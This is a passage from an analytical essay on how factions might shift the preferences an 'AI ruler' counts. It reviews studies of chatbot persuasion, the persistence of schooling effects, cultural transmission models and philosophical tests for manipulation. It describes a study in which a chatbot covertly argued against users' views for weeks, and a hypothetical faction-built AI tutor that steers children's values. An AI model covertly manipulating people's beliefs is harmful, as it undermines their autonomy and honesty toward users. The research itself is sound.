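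Kunievsky's two elites face the same costs, but real factions may not. The same paper by Hackenburg and colleagues warns that rich organizations may get the most persuasive systems first, and that the companies supplying them could decide which positions their models will argue for. In the last-period formula, a faction with k = 25 could overturn a majority of up to 70 percent, while a rival with k = 100 could not overturn one above 60 percent.

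The one estimate of the fall in monetary cost comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which puts AI persuasion at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, including the cost of getting people's attention. If k fell in the same proportion, a faction with the budget to move opinion by 10 points with older methods could move it by about 12 to 14 points with AI. This is a modest change, though the estimate comes from simulations and predates the models of 2026.

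### Getting supporters to act

An AI ruler might judge what people want partly from what they do, and persuasion affects actions differently from stated views. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models urged people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

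The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gather the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If an AI ruler treated petitions or donations as signs of how much people care, a faction could gain by mobilizing its existing supporters without persuading anyone new, much as it could under a rule that adds up the strength of people's preferences.

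### Changed opinions and changed values

People can change their minds about a policy, a candidate or a petition and still want the same things, as Ben did when he learned about the floods. A faction that changed people's values could expect to win on many issues at once, including ones that nobody has raised yet. There is much less evidence on whether a conversation can change people's values.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong judge short stories of wrongdoing, such as one about a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Participants rated each act's immorality on a nine-point scale and then discussed it with a chatbot. Ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for a stricter view and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Both changes were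 still present two weeks later, and ratings did not change for stories that people discussed with a neutral chatbot. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing.

One reason for caution is that only 26 people were in the comparison that included stricter judgments. Another is that the chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so it always pushed toward the middle of the scale. Extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. More importantly, the ratings are judgments of particular stories, so someone who comes to think less badly of the manager may have thought of an excuse for her and may care about fairness as much as before.

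Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured general values more directly. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, and gave them a standard questionnaire on how much they value things like achievement, security and helping others. Some discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed text written by AI. Those who talked with an AI then gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones, by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on the questionnaire's scale. By the next dilemma, which they handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

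Nobody in that experiment was trying to change anyone's values, so it doesn't show how much a determined faction could change them. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments designed to change values, which found small to medium effects, and a 30-minute exercise whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. They also note that a person's broader ordering of values usually takes years to change. A faction that wanted to change adults' values would probably need to keep trying for far longer than any of these experiments lasted.

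### Radio in Germany

Broadcasting can reach people who would never sit down for a political conversation. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared support for the Nazis in areas with and without access to radio. After the Weimar government introduced political news that favoured it, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio. When Hitler became chancellor in 1933, his party took control of broadcasting. Adena and colleagues found that the effect reversed within five weeks, and that radio raised the Nazi vote in the election that March.

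This resembles a change of turn in Kunievsky's model, where the same instrument pushes opinion one way and then the other. But the Nazis never had to build a majority too large for a rival to overturn, because they ended competitive elections. If an AI ruler let a majority stop counting its opponents' preferences, that majority would not need to grow so large either.

Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic radio broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and backfired where it had been weak. Kunievsky's cost function rules out backfiring, because Kunievsky assumes that more spending always moves opinion the way the spender wants. Where a message backfires, a faction would do better to spend its money where people are already sympathetic, or to choose another message.

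### If the effects are small and fade

These results could all be correct and still not matter, because most of the experiments paid people to sit through a political argument, which few would do unpaid, and most of the effect fades.

The best evidence for this view comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.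 Opinion on payments of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point in the first group, too little to distinguish from chance, and by about 21 points in the second.

The chatbot in the hidden campaign raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to steer people toward economics. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to raise it were no more persuaded, so limited exposure was only part of the problem. Users also rated the persuading chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Rivals could exploit that reaction. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people rated a chatbot as less persuasive when they had been led to see it as politically biased.

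The result for open conversations is more worrying, because a faction needs to reach only enough people to change the majority. In the earlier example with 48 supporters of A and 52 of B, A's side needs three converts. If an open conversation moves 21 percent of opponents, A's side would have to get about 14 of the 52 to take part. That is a lot of people to recruit, but a campaign could pay them or call at their doors. Basic income was also an easy test. Velez and colleagues chose it partly because most Americans have no firm view of it. A's side would need more conversations on a more familiar issue and fewer in a closer contest. Velez and colleagues accept that even effects as small as those of their hidden campaign could matter in a close election.

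How quickly the effects fade varies between studies, but none of these was permanent in full.

| Study | What changed | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with policies, after talking with GPT-4o | Full effect | 36 to 42 percent of it after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with policies, after talking with AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
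| The same study | Agreement with policies, after talking with a human persuader | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to detect reliably |
| The same study | Share of a £1 bonus given to charity, after talking with AI | 21.3 points | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinion of social media, in a side experiment | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |

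A faction can respond by repeating its campaign. Suppose each round moves opinion by 10 points and 40 percent of any shift survives until the next round a month later. After several rounds, the total shift would be 16.7 points just after each round and 6.7 points just before the next. If the rounds are ten months apart and only 15 percent survives, those figures fall to 11.8 and 1.8 points. Repetition therefore mostly maintains a shift and adds little to it unless the rounds are close together. Even these gains assume that people respond to the tenth round as they did to the first. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, and the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no clear growth over eight weeks.

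Fading also weakens the safe majorities in Kunievsky's model. If A raises its support from 56 to 60 percent and most of the gain disappears within months, B can wait and then reverse the rest. If an AI ruler keeps consulting people and can reverse its decisions, a faction would have to keep paying for persuasion indefinitely, which many would find too expensive. But if the AI is about to make an irreversible decision, such as whether to keep counting the minority's preferences, the effect has to last only until the AI counts people's preferences for that decision.

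## Why children are the cheapest people to convert

Most of the change a persuasive conversation makes to adults' opinions fades within months, perhaps because adults have older opinions to return to. A six-year-old has few settled views about land use or religion, so anyone who teaches her to love the forest has less to overcome. The influence can also last much longer. Suppose an AI ruler counts the preferences of everyone aged 18 or over, and people live to 80. A faction that converts a woman of 60 gains 20 years of her support. If it converts a girl of six, it has to wait 12 years but then gains 62. She may also pass her new values on to her children.

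Children are cheap to convert because families and governments already pay to raise them. Raising a child takes thousands of hours, compared with nine minutes for a conversation with a chatbot, but a faction that controls a school's textbooks pays only the extra cost of putting one message in them rather than another.

How soon the faction benefits depends on whose preferences the AI counts. If it counts children as well as adults, the quarter of humanity under fifteen has a say immediately, and parents and teachers can influence them more easily than they can influence older people.

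### Births, retention and schools

A group that wants more voices in the next generation can have more children, keep more of its own children in the group, or win over other people's children. Governments have tried to raise births among people they favour. Baudin and Stelter (2023), in *Kinder, Küche und Kirche, Family policies and fertility in the Third Reich*, describe how the Nazi government combined propaganda about the "Aryan Volk" with family policies such as a law to encourage marriage. But births add voices to a group only if the children stay in it.

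In a hypothetical society of 100 people, ten belong to group A. Couples in A have four children and all other couples have two. People marry within their own group, and nobody joins A from outside. A's retention rate, the fraction of children who keep their parents' group values as adults, is 80 percent.

A's ten people form five couples and have 20 children, of whom 16 stay and four leave. The other 90 people have 90 children. The next generation has 16 people in A and 94 outside it, so A's share rises from 10 to 14.5 percent. Those 16 have 32 children and keep between 25 and 26 of them, which brings A to 20.3 percent. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for two other retention rates.

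| Generation | A's share if it keeps 75% | If it keeps 80% | If it keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 14.5% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 20.3% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 22.9% | 27.0% | 41.5% |
| 4 | 27.9% | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| 5 | 32.7% | 40.6% | 68.0% |
| 6 | 37.0% | 46.2% | 76.9% |
| 7 | 40.5% | 50.6% | 82.6% |

With 80 percent retention, A passes half in the seventh generation. With 95 percent, it does so in the fourth.

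If A's share is s and its retention rate is r, its share in the next generation is 2rs/(1 + s), because A's members have two children each and everyone else has one. The share stops changing when it reaches 2r − 1, which is 60 percent for a group that keeps 80 percent of its children and 90 percent for one that keeps 95 percent. A group that keeps 75 percent approaches half but never passes it. If A kept only 55 percent, it would stay at a tenth of the population forever, despite its higher birth rate.

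Under majority rule, the difference between 75 and 80 percent decides whether A ever governs. In the first generation, that difference is one child out of 110, whom both sides have reason to try to win over.

Higher retention can also help A more than extra births. Raising retention from 80 to 95 percent brings A's majority forward by three generations. If retention stayed at 80 percent, A's couples would need more than five children each to reach a majority as soon, because with exactly five, A would have 49.2 percent in the fourth generation. A few hours a week of the group's own teaching would burden most families less than another child would.

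The obvious weakness of this strategy is how long it takes. If a generation lasts 25 years, the fourth is a century away and the seventh 175 years, and birth rates seldom stay constant for that long. A politician facing an election would ignore such distant gains, but a religious body that expected an AI ruler to last might not. If it discounted the future by 1 percent a year, bringing the majority forward from the seventh generation to the fourth would more than double the majority's present value. Under proportional division, A doesn't have to wait for a majority to benefit, because its share of 100 plots rises from 10 to between 14 and 15 within one generation.

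While A is small, most children belong to other people. Raising retention from 80 to 95 percent gains A three children in the first generation. Winning over one in thirty of the other 90 children would gain it as many, so a small group with influence over schools might care more about schools than about its own birth rate.

### How hard parents try

The example takes the retention rate as given. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier treat it as something parents choose. Parents in their model care about their children but use their own tastes to judge their children's lives, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. A devout mother who wants her son to be happy still thinks he will be better off devout. A persuader likewise judges a conversion by the persuader's own tastes.

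Parents choose an effort d between 0 and 1, which is also their chance of passing on their values directly. If they fail, the child copies a random member of society. When a fraction q of society shares the parents' values, the child ends up with those values with probability d + (1 − d)q. The burden of effort rises with d, and a simple version sets it at d²/2. If m is how much the parents would mind the child turning out differently, their best choice is d = m(1 − q).

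The formula shows why minority parents may try harder to teach their children. Suppose m is 0.8 for everyone and A is 10 percent of society. Parents in A choose an effort of 0.72, because a child they fail to teach will probably copy an outsider. Other parents choose only 0.08, because their children would probably pick up the same preferences from neighbours anyway. A keeps about 75 percent of its children. If A grew to half of society, its parents' effort would fall to 0.4, but A would still keep 70 percent because its children would have more members of A to copy. Since retention changes so little in this example, the fixed rate used earlier is a better approximation than it may seem.

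When every group has the same number of children, A grows as long as its parents try harder than other parents, and its share stops changing when the two efforts are equal. That share is A's m, or how much its parents mind losing their children to the other group, divided by the sum of both groups' m. Two groups that mind equally end up with half each, but if A's parents mind three times as much as the others, A ends up with 75 percent. Neither group disappears, but the one whose parents mind more ends up larger.

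*Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000), also by Bisin and Verdier, adds marriage to the model. Members of minorities search harder for a spouse from their own group and spend more on teaching their children, so society again stays mixed. Bisin and Verdier's later review, *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, cites widespread evidence that ethnic and religious traits survive across generations, which the model predicts and a simple melting pot would not produce.

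An AI ruler would hardly change how one family brings up a child, because one future voice is worth so little. A group's leaders have more to gain, since they can affect thousands of families. They can pay for schools, discourage mixed marriages, or raise m by convincing parents that losing a child to the outside world is a tragedy. The chapter *Cultural Transmission and Religion* extends the model to religious leaders and institutions that deliberately influence what the next generation believes.

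Schools matter in the model because they change whom a child copies. Suppose A, still 10 percent of society, gains control of the schools, and half of the children whose parents fail to teach them directly now copy A's values from school. The other half still copy a random person. If no parents changed their behaviour, A would grow to 54 percent in one generation. But other parents now have much more to fear, so they raise their teaching effort from 0.08 to 0.44, while A's parents reduce theirs. As a result, A reaches 35 percent, compared with 16 percent without the schools. An AI tutor designed by one faction could have the same effect if children spent enough time with it to copy its values.

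### Why rulers built schools

Rulers seem to have reasoned similarly. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* that states frightened by rebellions expanded primary schooling largely to make future citizens obedient. Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025) reports that, in Paglayan's account, internal conflicts such as food riots and peasant revolts predict the growth of schooling more consistently than industrialization, democratization or wars between states.

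Paglayan tested part of this argument on 40 European and Latin American countries, using enrollment figures that begin in 1828. Twelve of the countries had a civil war under an undemocratic government. On average, 20 percent of their children were in primary school just before the war and 32 percent were twenty years after it. Paglayan attributes about 11 points of the rise to the war, based on a comparison with countries that had no civil war. Banking crises had no such effect, so crises in general do not explain the rise. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government concentrated its new schools in provinces that had rebelled.

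The elites in this history could also send soldiers against rebels or buy them off with land or lower taxes, and both worked faster than schooling. Schools appealed to them as a long-term investment because they believed children were easier to mould than adults. Frederick II of Prussia wanted village children to learn religion and morals, but not to learn so much that they would run off to the cities to become secretaries.

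Something else that changed in the same countries at the same time could explain the statistics, and the pattern has exceptions. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that nearly all white men in the United States could vote by the 1830s, before mass public schooling, and that the American Civil War did not set off the kind of state school-building seen elsewhere. The Cato Institute's review of *Raised to Obey* calls the historical evidence powerful but suggests that Paglayan may go too far in blaming indoctrination for what happens in schools today. Paglayan's evidence also concerns what rulers hoped schools would do, and they may have been wrong about what schools could do.

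### New textbooks in China

The best test of whether schools can change political views comes from China, where the government rewrote the high school politics curriculum with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". Provinces introduced the new textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. Students who started high school one year apart in the same province could therefore study different textbooks, while students of the same ages in another province studied the same ones.

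In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this timing to separate the effect of the books from differences between provinces and between age groups. They surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Most of these shifts were between 10 and 20 percent of a standard deviation. Students' trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books had not made them more trusting overall.

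To compare this with other kinds of persuasion, Cantoni and colleagues calculated what percentage of the people who would otherwise have rejected a view held it because of the new books. The median of these persuasion rates was 8 percent, and more than a quarter of the questions gave rates above 20 percent. Earlier research had put the rate for Fox News at 3 to 8 percent. The students had left high school by the time they answered, some several years before, so the effect had outlasted the exams.

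An 8 percent rate would matter a great deal if it applied to group membership. Suppose members of A have no more children than anyone else, all of those children stay in the group, and A wins over 8 percent of other people's children in each generation. If A starts with 10 percent of the population, it passes half in the eighth generation, or in the fourth if it wins over 15 percent.

The comparison probably overstates how well schools change preferences, because the new textbooks changed what students believed about the government more than what they cared about. The government also wanted students to feel a stronger national identity that united ethnic groups, and to care more about the environment. The effect on identity was too small to distinguish from chance, and attitudes to the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one the government wanted. Some of the changes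 the government did achieve may have come from new information. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who had used the new one knew more about China's elections. They were not significantly more active in politics, although they had few chances to be at Peking University.

It is also hard to know how far the results extend beyond elite students. These students had learned their textbooks unusually well, which would make the effect larger, but they were also known as the most liberal and critical students in the country, which would make it smaller. Cantoni and colleagues think the effect may be larger among other students. The textbooks changed what these students thought of their government even though they knew the Communist Party had influenced the curriculum and many could read other views online.

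### Growing up under the Nazis

Nazi Germany went much further. Schools taught racial hatred in every subject, and children had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects of this teaching in national surveys from 1996 and 2006, using answers from about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities.

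Respondents counted as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4 percent of all respondents met this standard, compared with about 10 percent of those born in the 1930s. After allowing for education and other personal characteristics, people born in that decade were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed anti-Semites than other respondents, whose rate was 3.6 percent.

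The youngest of them were only six when the regime fell, and they had since spent more than fifty years in a country whose governments rejected what they had learned. In the experiments on adults, most of the effect of talking with an AI disappeared within months. The two kinds of study measure different things, but their results fit the idea that early influence lasts longer.

People born in the 1930s lived through bombing, hunger and defeat as children, which could also have affected their attitudes. Every part of Germany had Nazi schools, so Voigtländer and Voth could not compare children who attended them with children who did not. Their best evidence against wartime hardship as the explanation is that the extra anti-Semitism of the 1930s generation was greatest in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912. That pattern makes sense if schools were building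 on what families already believed, but hardship would not obviously produce it.

The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not predict how much more anti-Semitic this generation became. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organizations probably mattered most. Adena and colleagues found that radio raised the Nazi vote in March 1933, so it may have been better at winning votes than at shaping children's lifelong beliefs.

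Some of those children passed on what they had been taught. In towns where the 1930s generation had an especially high share of extremists, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were also more anti-Semitic than expected from the town's earlier history. A faction that converts one generation of children may therefore gain some of the next without further effort.

Still, about nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed anti-Semites by this measure when surveyed. Some had probably never accepted the teaching, and others had changed their minds since. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former Hitler Youth member who thought children had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to resist, and that few parents were.

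### When schools backfire

Parents who resist can prevent a school from indoctrinating their children, and sometimes the school's attempt backfires. If indoctrination often fails, a faction might have little reason to try it.

The clearest evidence comes from laws against teaching in German. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 American states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools, mostly out of hostility to Germany during and after the First World War. Ohio and Indiana banned German by name, in private as well as public schools. *Backlash*, a 2016 working paper by Fouka, uses census and army records to compare what the children of German immigrants in those two states did as adults with what their counterparts did in neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. It also compares children who were at school under the bans with older ones who had already left.

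The bans appear to have made children with two German parents more German. They were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children more distinctively German names, a shift comparable to calling a son Adelbert rather than Ted. Germans had been among the best integrated immigrants before the First World War, so one might have expected assimilation to work.

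Fouka uses Bisin and Verdier's model to explain the backlash. When schools stopped passing on German culture, parents who cared about it did more to teach it themselves. Consistent with this, the backlash was greater where Germans were a smaller share of the population, and where more of them were Lutherans, whose church had emphasized schooling in German. It was weaker, or even reversed, among children with only one German parent. American Catholics responded to hostile public schools on a larger scale, by building a separate school system that, according to the Cato Institute, taught more than 12 percent of the country's schoolchildren at its peak in the mid-1960s.

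The direction of the German backlash is better established than its size. Fouka's 2020 article, the published version of the study, reports the same three effects. But Fouka's 2023 slides, *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, show that no more than about 10 percent volunteered in any group compared, so a fall of 7 to 9 points is barely possible. According to SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, other researchers found that English-only laws made very little difference to literacy, schooling or army service across all immigrant children who did not speak English at home.

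A faction that provoked a backlash could end up worse off than if it had done nothing. Suppose the majority in the earlier example uses the schools to try to lower A's retention rate from 80 percent to 75, which would keep A out of power for good. If the campaign instead offends A's parents and raises the rate to 85 percent, A becomes the majority in the sixth generation rather than the seventh, so A's leaders might even welcome a clumsy campaign.

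The risk of backlash is a reason for factions to be careful and will deter some, but the incentive remains because the same methods have worked elsewhere. Fouka counts nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia as successes, and the secularization of Turkish schools and the forced use of German in Prussia as cases of backlash. Pupils in Catalan schools came to identify more strongly with Catalan independence. Results may differ because those schools restored a language that the region's majority already valued, whereas the laws in Ohio and Indiana took a language away from a minority. The Ohio and Indiana bans also changed only the language of teaching, while China's reform changed what the textbooks taught and moved opinion in most of the directions the government wanted.

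Fouka concludes that backlash is less likely when the goal is attainable, joining the majority brings large rewards, and the authorities enforce the policy strictly. A majority with an AI ruler on its side could arrange the last two conditions more easily than any government has. The AI could direct resources to families who conformed and detect those who taught something else at home. The German families in Ohio and Indiana also had a court to turn to, and in 1923 the US Supreme Court struck down the restrictions on private schools. Under an AI with the final say, families would have no such court unless the AI's designers had provided one.

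## Telling acceptable influence from manipulation and indoctrination

Parents, teachers, friends and broadcasters have influenced nearly everything people want, so an AI ruler that ignored every preference someone else had influenced would have almost none left to count. It needs to distinguish influence whose results it should accept from influence whose results it should discount or prevent. Most remedies for the conversion incentive depend on this distinction, whether they outlaw propaganda or use idealization to remove its effects. Philosophers have been trying to define the distinction for decades, mostly with medical consent, advertising and schools in mind.

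Rational persuasion gives people reasons and leaves them to judge, as when a neighbour shows Ben the flood records. Coercion makes the consequences of refusing so bad that no one could reasonably expect a person to refuse. Manipulation is the usual name for objectionable influence that is neither, such as guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several rival definitions and notes that some philosophers think no definition will work. Propaganda is organized persuasion of a large public for a cause. It can be true, false or purely emotional, so the label alone isn't enough to decide whether an AI ruler should discount the preferences it produces.

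Most people agree that indoctrination is a fault in teaching but disagree about what the fault is. *Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) sorts theories by whether they concern what teachers teach, how they teach it, or what happens to the students. A popular theory about content defines indoctrination as teaching an ideology. That definition would cover ordinary civic education, which promotes the ideology of liberal democracy. Limiting the definition to false or unjustified ideologies doesn't help much, because reasonable people disagree about which those are. An AI ruler would have to settle that disagreement before it could count anyone's preferences.

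### Four tests

One test is whether the influence bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would do so if it worked as well as people imagine, because it would change what viewers did without giving them anything to think about. If the test rules out only such extreme cases, guilt trips and nagging pass, since their targets can still think. Extending it to all non-rational influence would also rule out graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule, and dressing up for a job interview. Some appeals to emotion could be treated as rational, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one then has to say which, and that is close to the original question of which influences are manipulative.

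The test also works badly for teaching. Ranalli notes that teachers must get pupils to accept some principles of reasoning before the pupils can question anything. And skilled indoctrinators often engage their students' reason by teaching them arguments for the doctrine and answers to its critics.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily notice. This fits subliminal advertising but not nagging or peer pressure, which are easy to notice. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, uses the narrower idea of covert influence, which explains a person's preference only as long as the person is unaware of the influence. In an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. Viewers who find out may still want ice cream,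 but either they now have their own reasons for wanting it or the desire has become an unwelcome craving.

A practical check, then, is to tell people what influenced them and see whether they keep the preference. But an AI that discounted only hidden influence would not discount the open conversations that Velez and colleagues found far more persuasive than a hidden campaign.

Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery that leaves someone with a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters little. They disagree about whether to judge faults by the influencer's own opinion or by the truth. Under the first standard, a sincere fanatic never manipulates anyone. To apply the second standard, an AI ruler would have to know which emotions a situation warrants. Defining manipulation as trickery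 leaves out pressure, as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so some philosophers define it as either trickery or pressure.

The remaining test is whether people resist evidence they encounter afterwards. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena argue that indoctrination produces close-minded belief, in which people cannot or will not give due regard to contrary reasons because they are too attached to the belief. Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, thinks the deeper fault is holding a belief without regard to evidence, whatever the cause. On either view, indoctrination comes in degrees and people can recover from it. Ranalli's *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* (2022) adds a sign to look for in the teaching itself, a warning that it is wrong to take the alternatives seriously.

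An AI ruler could apply this test fairly easily by telling Ben about a drain that would stop the floods and seeing whether he reconsiders. The test is less useful for fundamental preferences, because someone who cares more about old trees than about houses has made no factual claim that evidence could overturn.

It can also be reasonable to be closed-minded. Ranalli's example is someone who refuses to consider that the Earth might be flat, and Battaly (2018) argues that closed-mindedness can be a virtue in an environment hostile to knowledge. A society in which factions use AI to persuade people easily might be such an environment. The test would then fail people who had stopped listening to protect themselves and pass those a faction had just persuaded.

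### Five cases

Suppose the AI ruler is about to decide what to do with the tract of land, and five things have influenced people's preferences.

- **A campaign:** Supporters of the forest tell everyone that the land floods each spring. This is true, but they leave out that a cheap drain would fix it.
- **A film:** A story about an old forester moves audiences to tears, and many come out wanting the forest. They have learned no new facts.
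- **An upbringing:** Ema's parents raised her in a faith that holds the land sacred, and she wants the shrine.
- **A course:** A university lecturer in ethics assigns more reading on duties to nature than on duties to the homeless.
- **A tutor:** A patient AI teaches a child for years. It answers every question honestly but chooses the topics, and it often brings up woodland and seldom housing.

| | Bypasses reason? | Hidden? | Trickery? | Resistance to evidence? |
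|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | No | The omission is | If the campaigners know the drain matters | Unlikely |
| Film | Partly, through feeling | No | If the feeling is out of proportion | Unlikely |
| Upbringing | At first, like all early teaching | From a young child | Not if the parents are sincere | In some families |
| Course | Partly, through the choice of reading | Partly | Not if the lecturer is sincere | Unlikely |
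| Tutor | No | Unless the pupil learns how it picks topics | Depends on who set the topics, and why | Unlikely |

The campaign can steer even people who reason perfectly. Suppose twenty true facts of equal weight bear on the decision, ten for the forest and ten for housing, and people hear eight of the facts for the forest but only two of those for housing. Anyone who weighs these ten facts correctly, without knowing how the campaigners chose them, will favour the forest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar worry about nutrition labels, which may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. But the campaign's rivals can supply the missing facts, which seems a better remedy than discounting the preferences of everyone who heard the campaign.

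The film appeals to feelings, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama may not be wrong. Whether the director behaved badly is also a separate question from whether the audience's new preferences should count. A viewer who now wants the forest has done nothing wrong, and discounting her preference would take away her say because of something another person did. The same is true of adults whose teachers indoctrinated them as children.

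Ema would probably have had a different faith in a different family, but that alone doesn't make her upbringing indoctrination. In *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson (2016) distinguish beliefs people hold by accident of culture from beliefs that come from a systematic effort to make people accept what they would otherwise reject. They imagine a minister in 1880s New York who preaches against votes for women. He once sympathized with a feminist book he came across through a radical aunt, but his seminary teachers rebuked him for it. By this standard, it matters whether Ema's parents and teachers punished her doubts.

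The course raises a more general difficulty, because no reading list is neutral. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Sonia Maria Pavel argues that no neutral procedure can separate education from indoctrination. People learn to think critically partly through non-rational processes, such as growing up with a particular language or being impressed by Socrates. Students who take one philosophy course can't judge whether the lecturer chose the right authors unless they nearly become philosophers themselves. A teacher in Idaho received a reprimand for a sign reading "Everyone is welcome here", and Pavel points out that bare walls would shape children too. She concludes that people have to argue about what schools should teach and cannot avoid the argument by defining indoctrination.

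Pavel's argument makes a clean line between acceptable influence and manipulation unlikely, but some choices of topics can still be less acceptable than others. In an analogy from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately pushes a rival for a job out of the door.

The tutor also has to choose some topics, but a faction might have set it to pick the ones that win supporters. A tutor that only followed the child's curiosity could give equally honest answers, so an AI ruler couldn't tell the two apart by checking the answers. It would have to look at how each tutor picks topics and what it leaves out over the years. A system that tries many lessons and keeps the ones that hold children's attention could also come to favour woodland without anyone intending it. Some philosophers would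 still call this manipulation if the designers took too little care over how the system influenced people. In *The Philosophy of Indoctrination* (2025), Ranalli counts technological systems among the possible sources of indoctrination.

### Wants shaped by bad circumstances

Circumstances can also distort preferences without any persuader. An adaptive preference is a want that someone has adjusted to fit what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated the idea with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thought such preferences a poor basis for social choices because they form without people's control or awareness. He contrasted them with character planning, in which people knowingly fit their wants to their situation. Colburn argues that the difference is covert influence. The fox could not keep believing the grapes were sour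 if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach.

An AI ruler that took preferences adapted to deprivation at face value could neglect the people who most needed help. Martha Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes one of Amartya Sen's examples, a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 percent described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5 percent of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. A ruler that allocated medical care according to how dissatisfied people were with their health would have sent most of it to the men.

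Nussbaum thinks Elster condemns too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people are better off for dropping such wishes. The widows' case is different because people have a right to health. Telling the two apart therefore requires a theory of what people are entitled to, and Nussbaum offers a list of central human capabilities.

A ruler could abuse such a theory to override anyone by calling their wants adaptive. Nussbaum acknowledges that critics accuse feminists of brainwashing women in this way. Part of her answer is that policy should enable people to do the things on her list without forcing them to. She also describes women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme changed their outlook. Afterwards they demanded clean water and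 electricity, and they would not have chosen to go back.

The women's approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because successfully indoctrinated people would also be glad of their indoctrination. Their need for clean water is better evidence, because it didn't depend on what anyone had told them. *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo, 2016) proposes judging the options people have rather than the one they prefer. An AI ruler could provide better options and then ask people again what they prefer, without discounting anyone's preferences in the meantime.

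Factions would have a strong incentive to mislabel their opponents as indoctrinated or oppressed, because persuading the AI to discount those opponents' preferences would change the count just as killing them would.

### Baum's circularity argument

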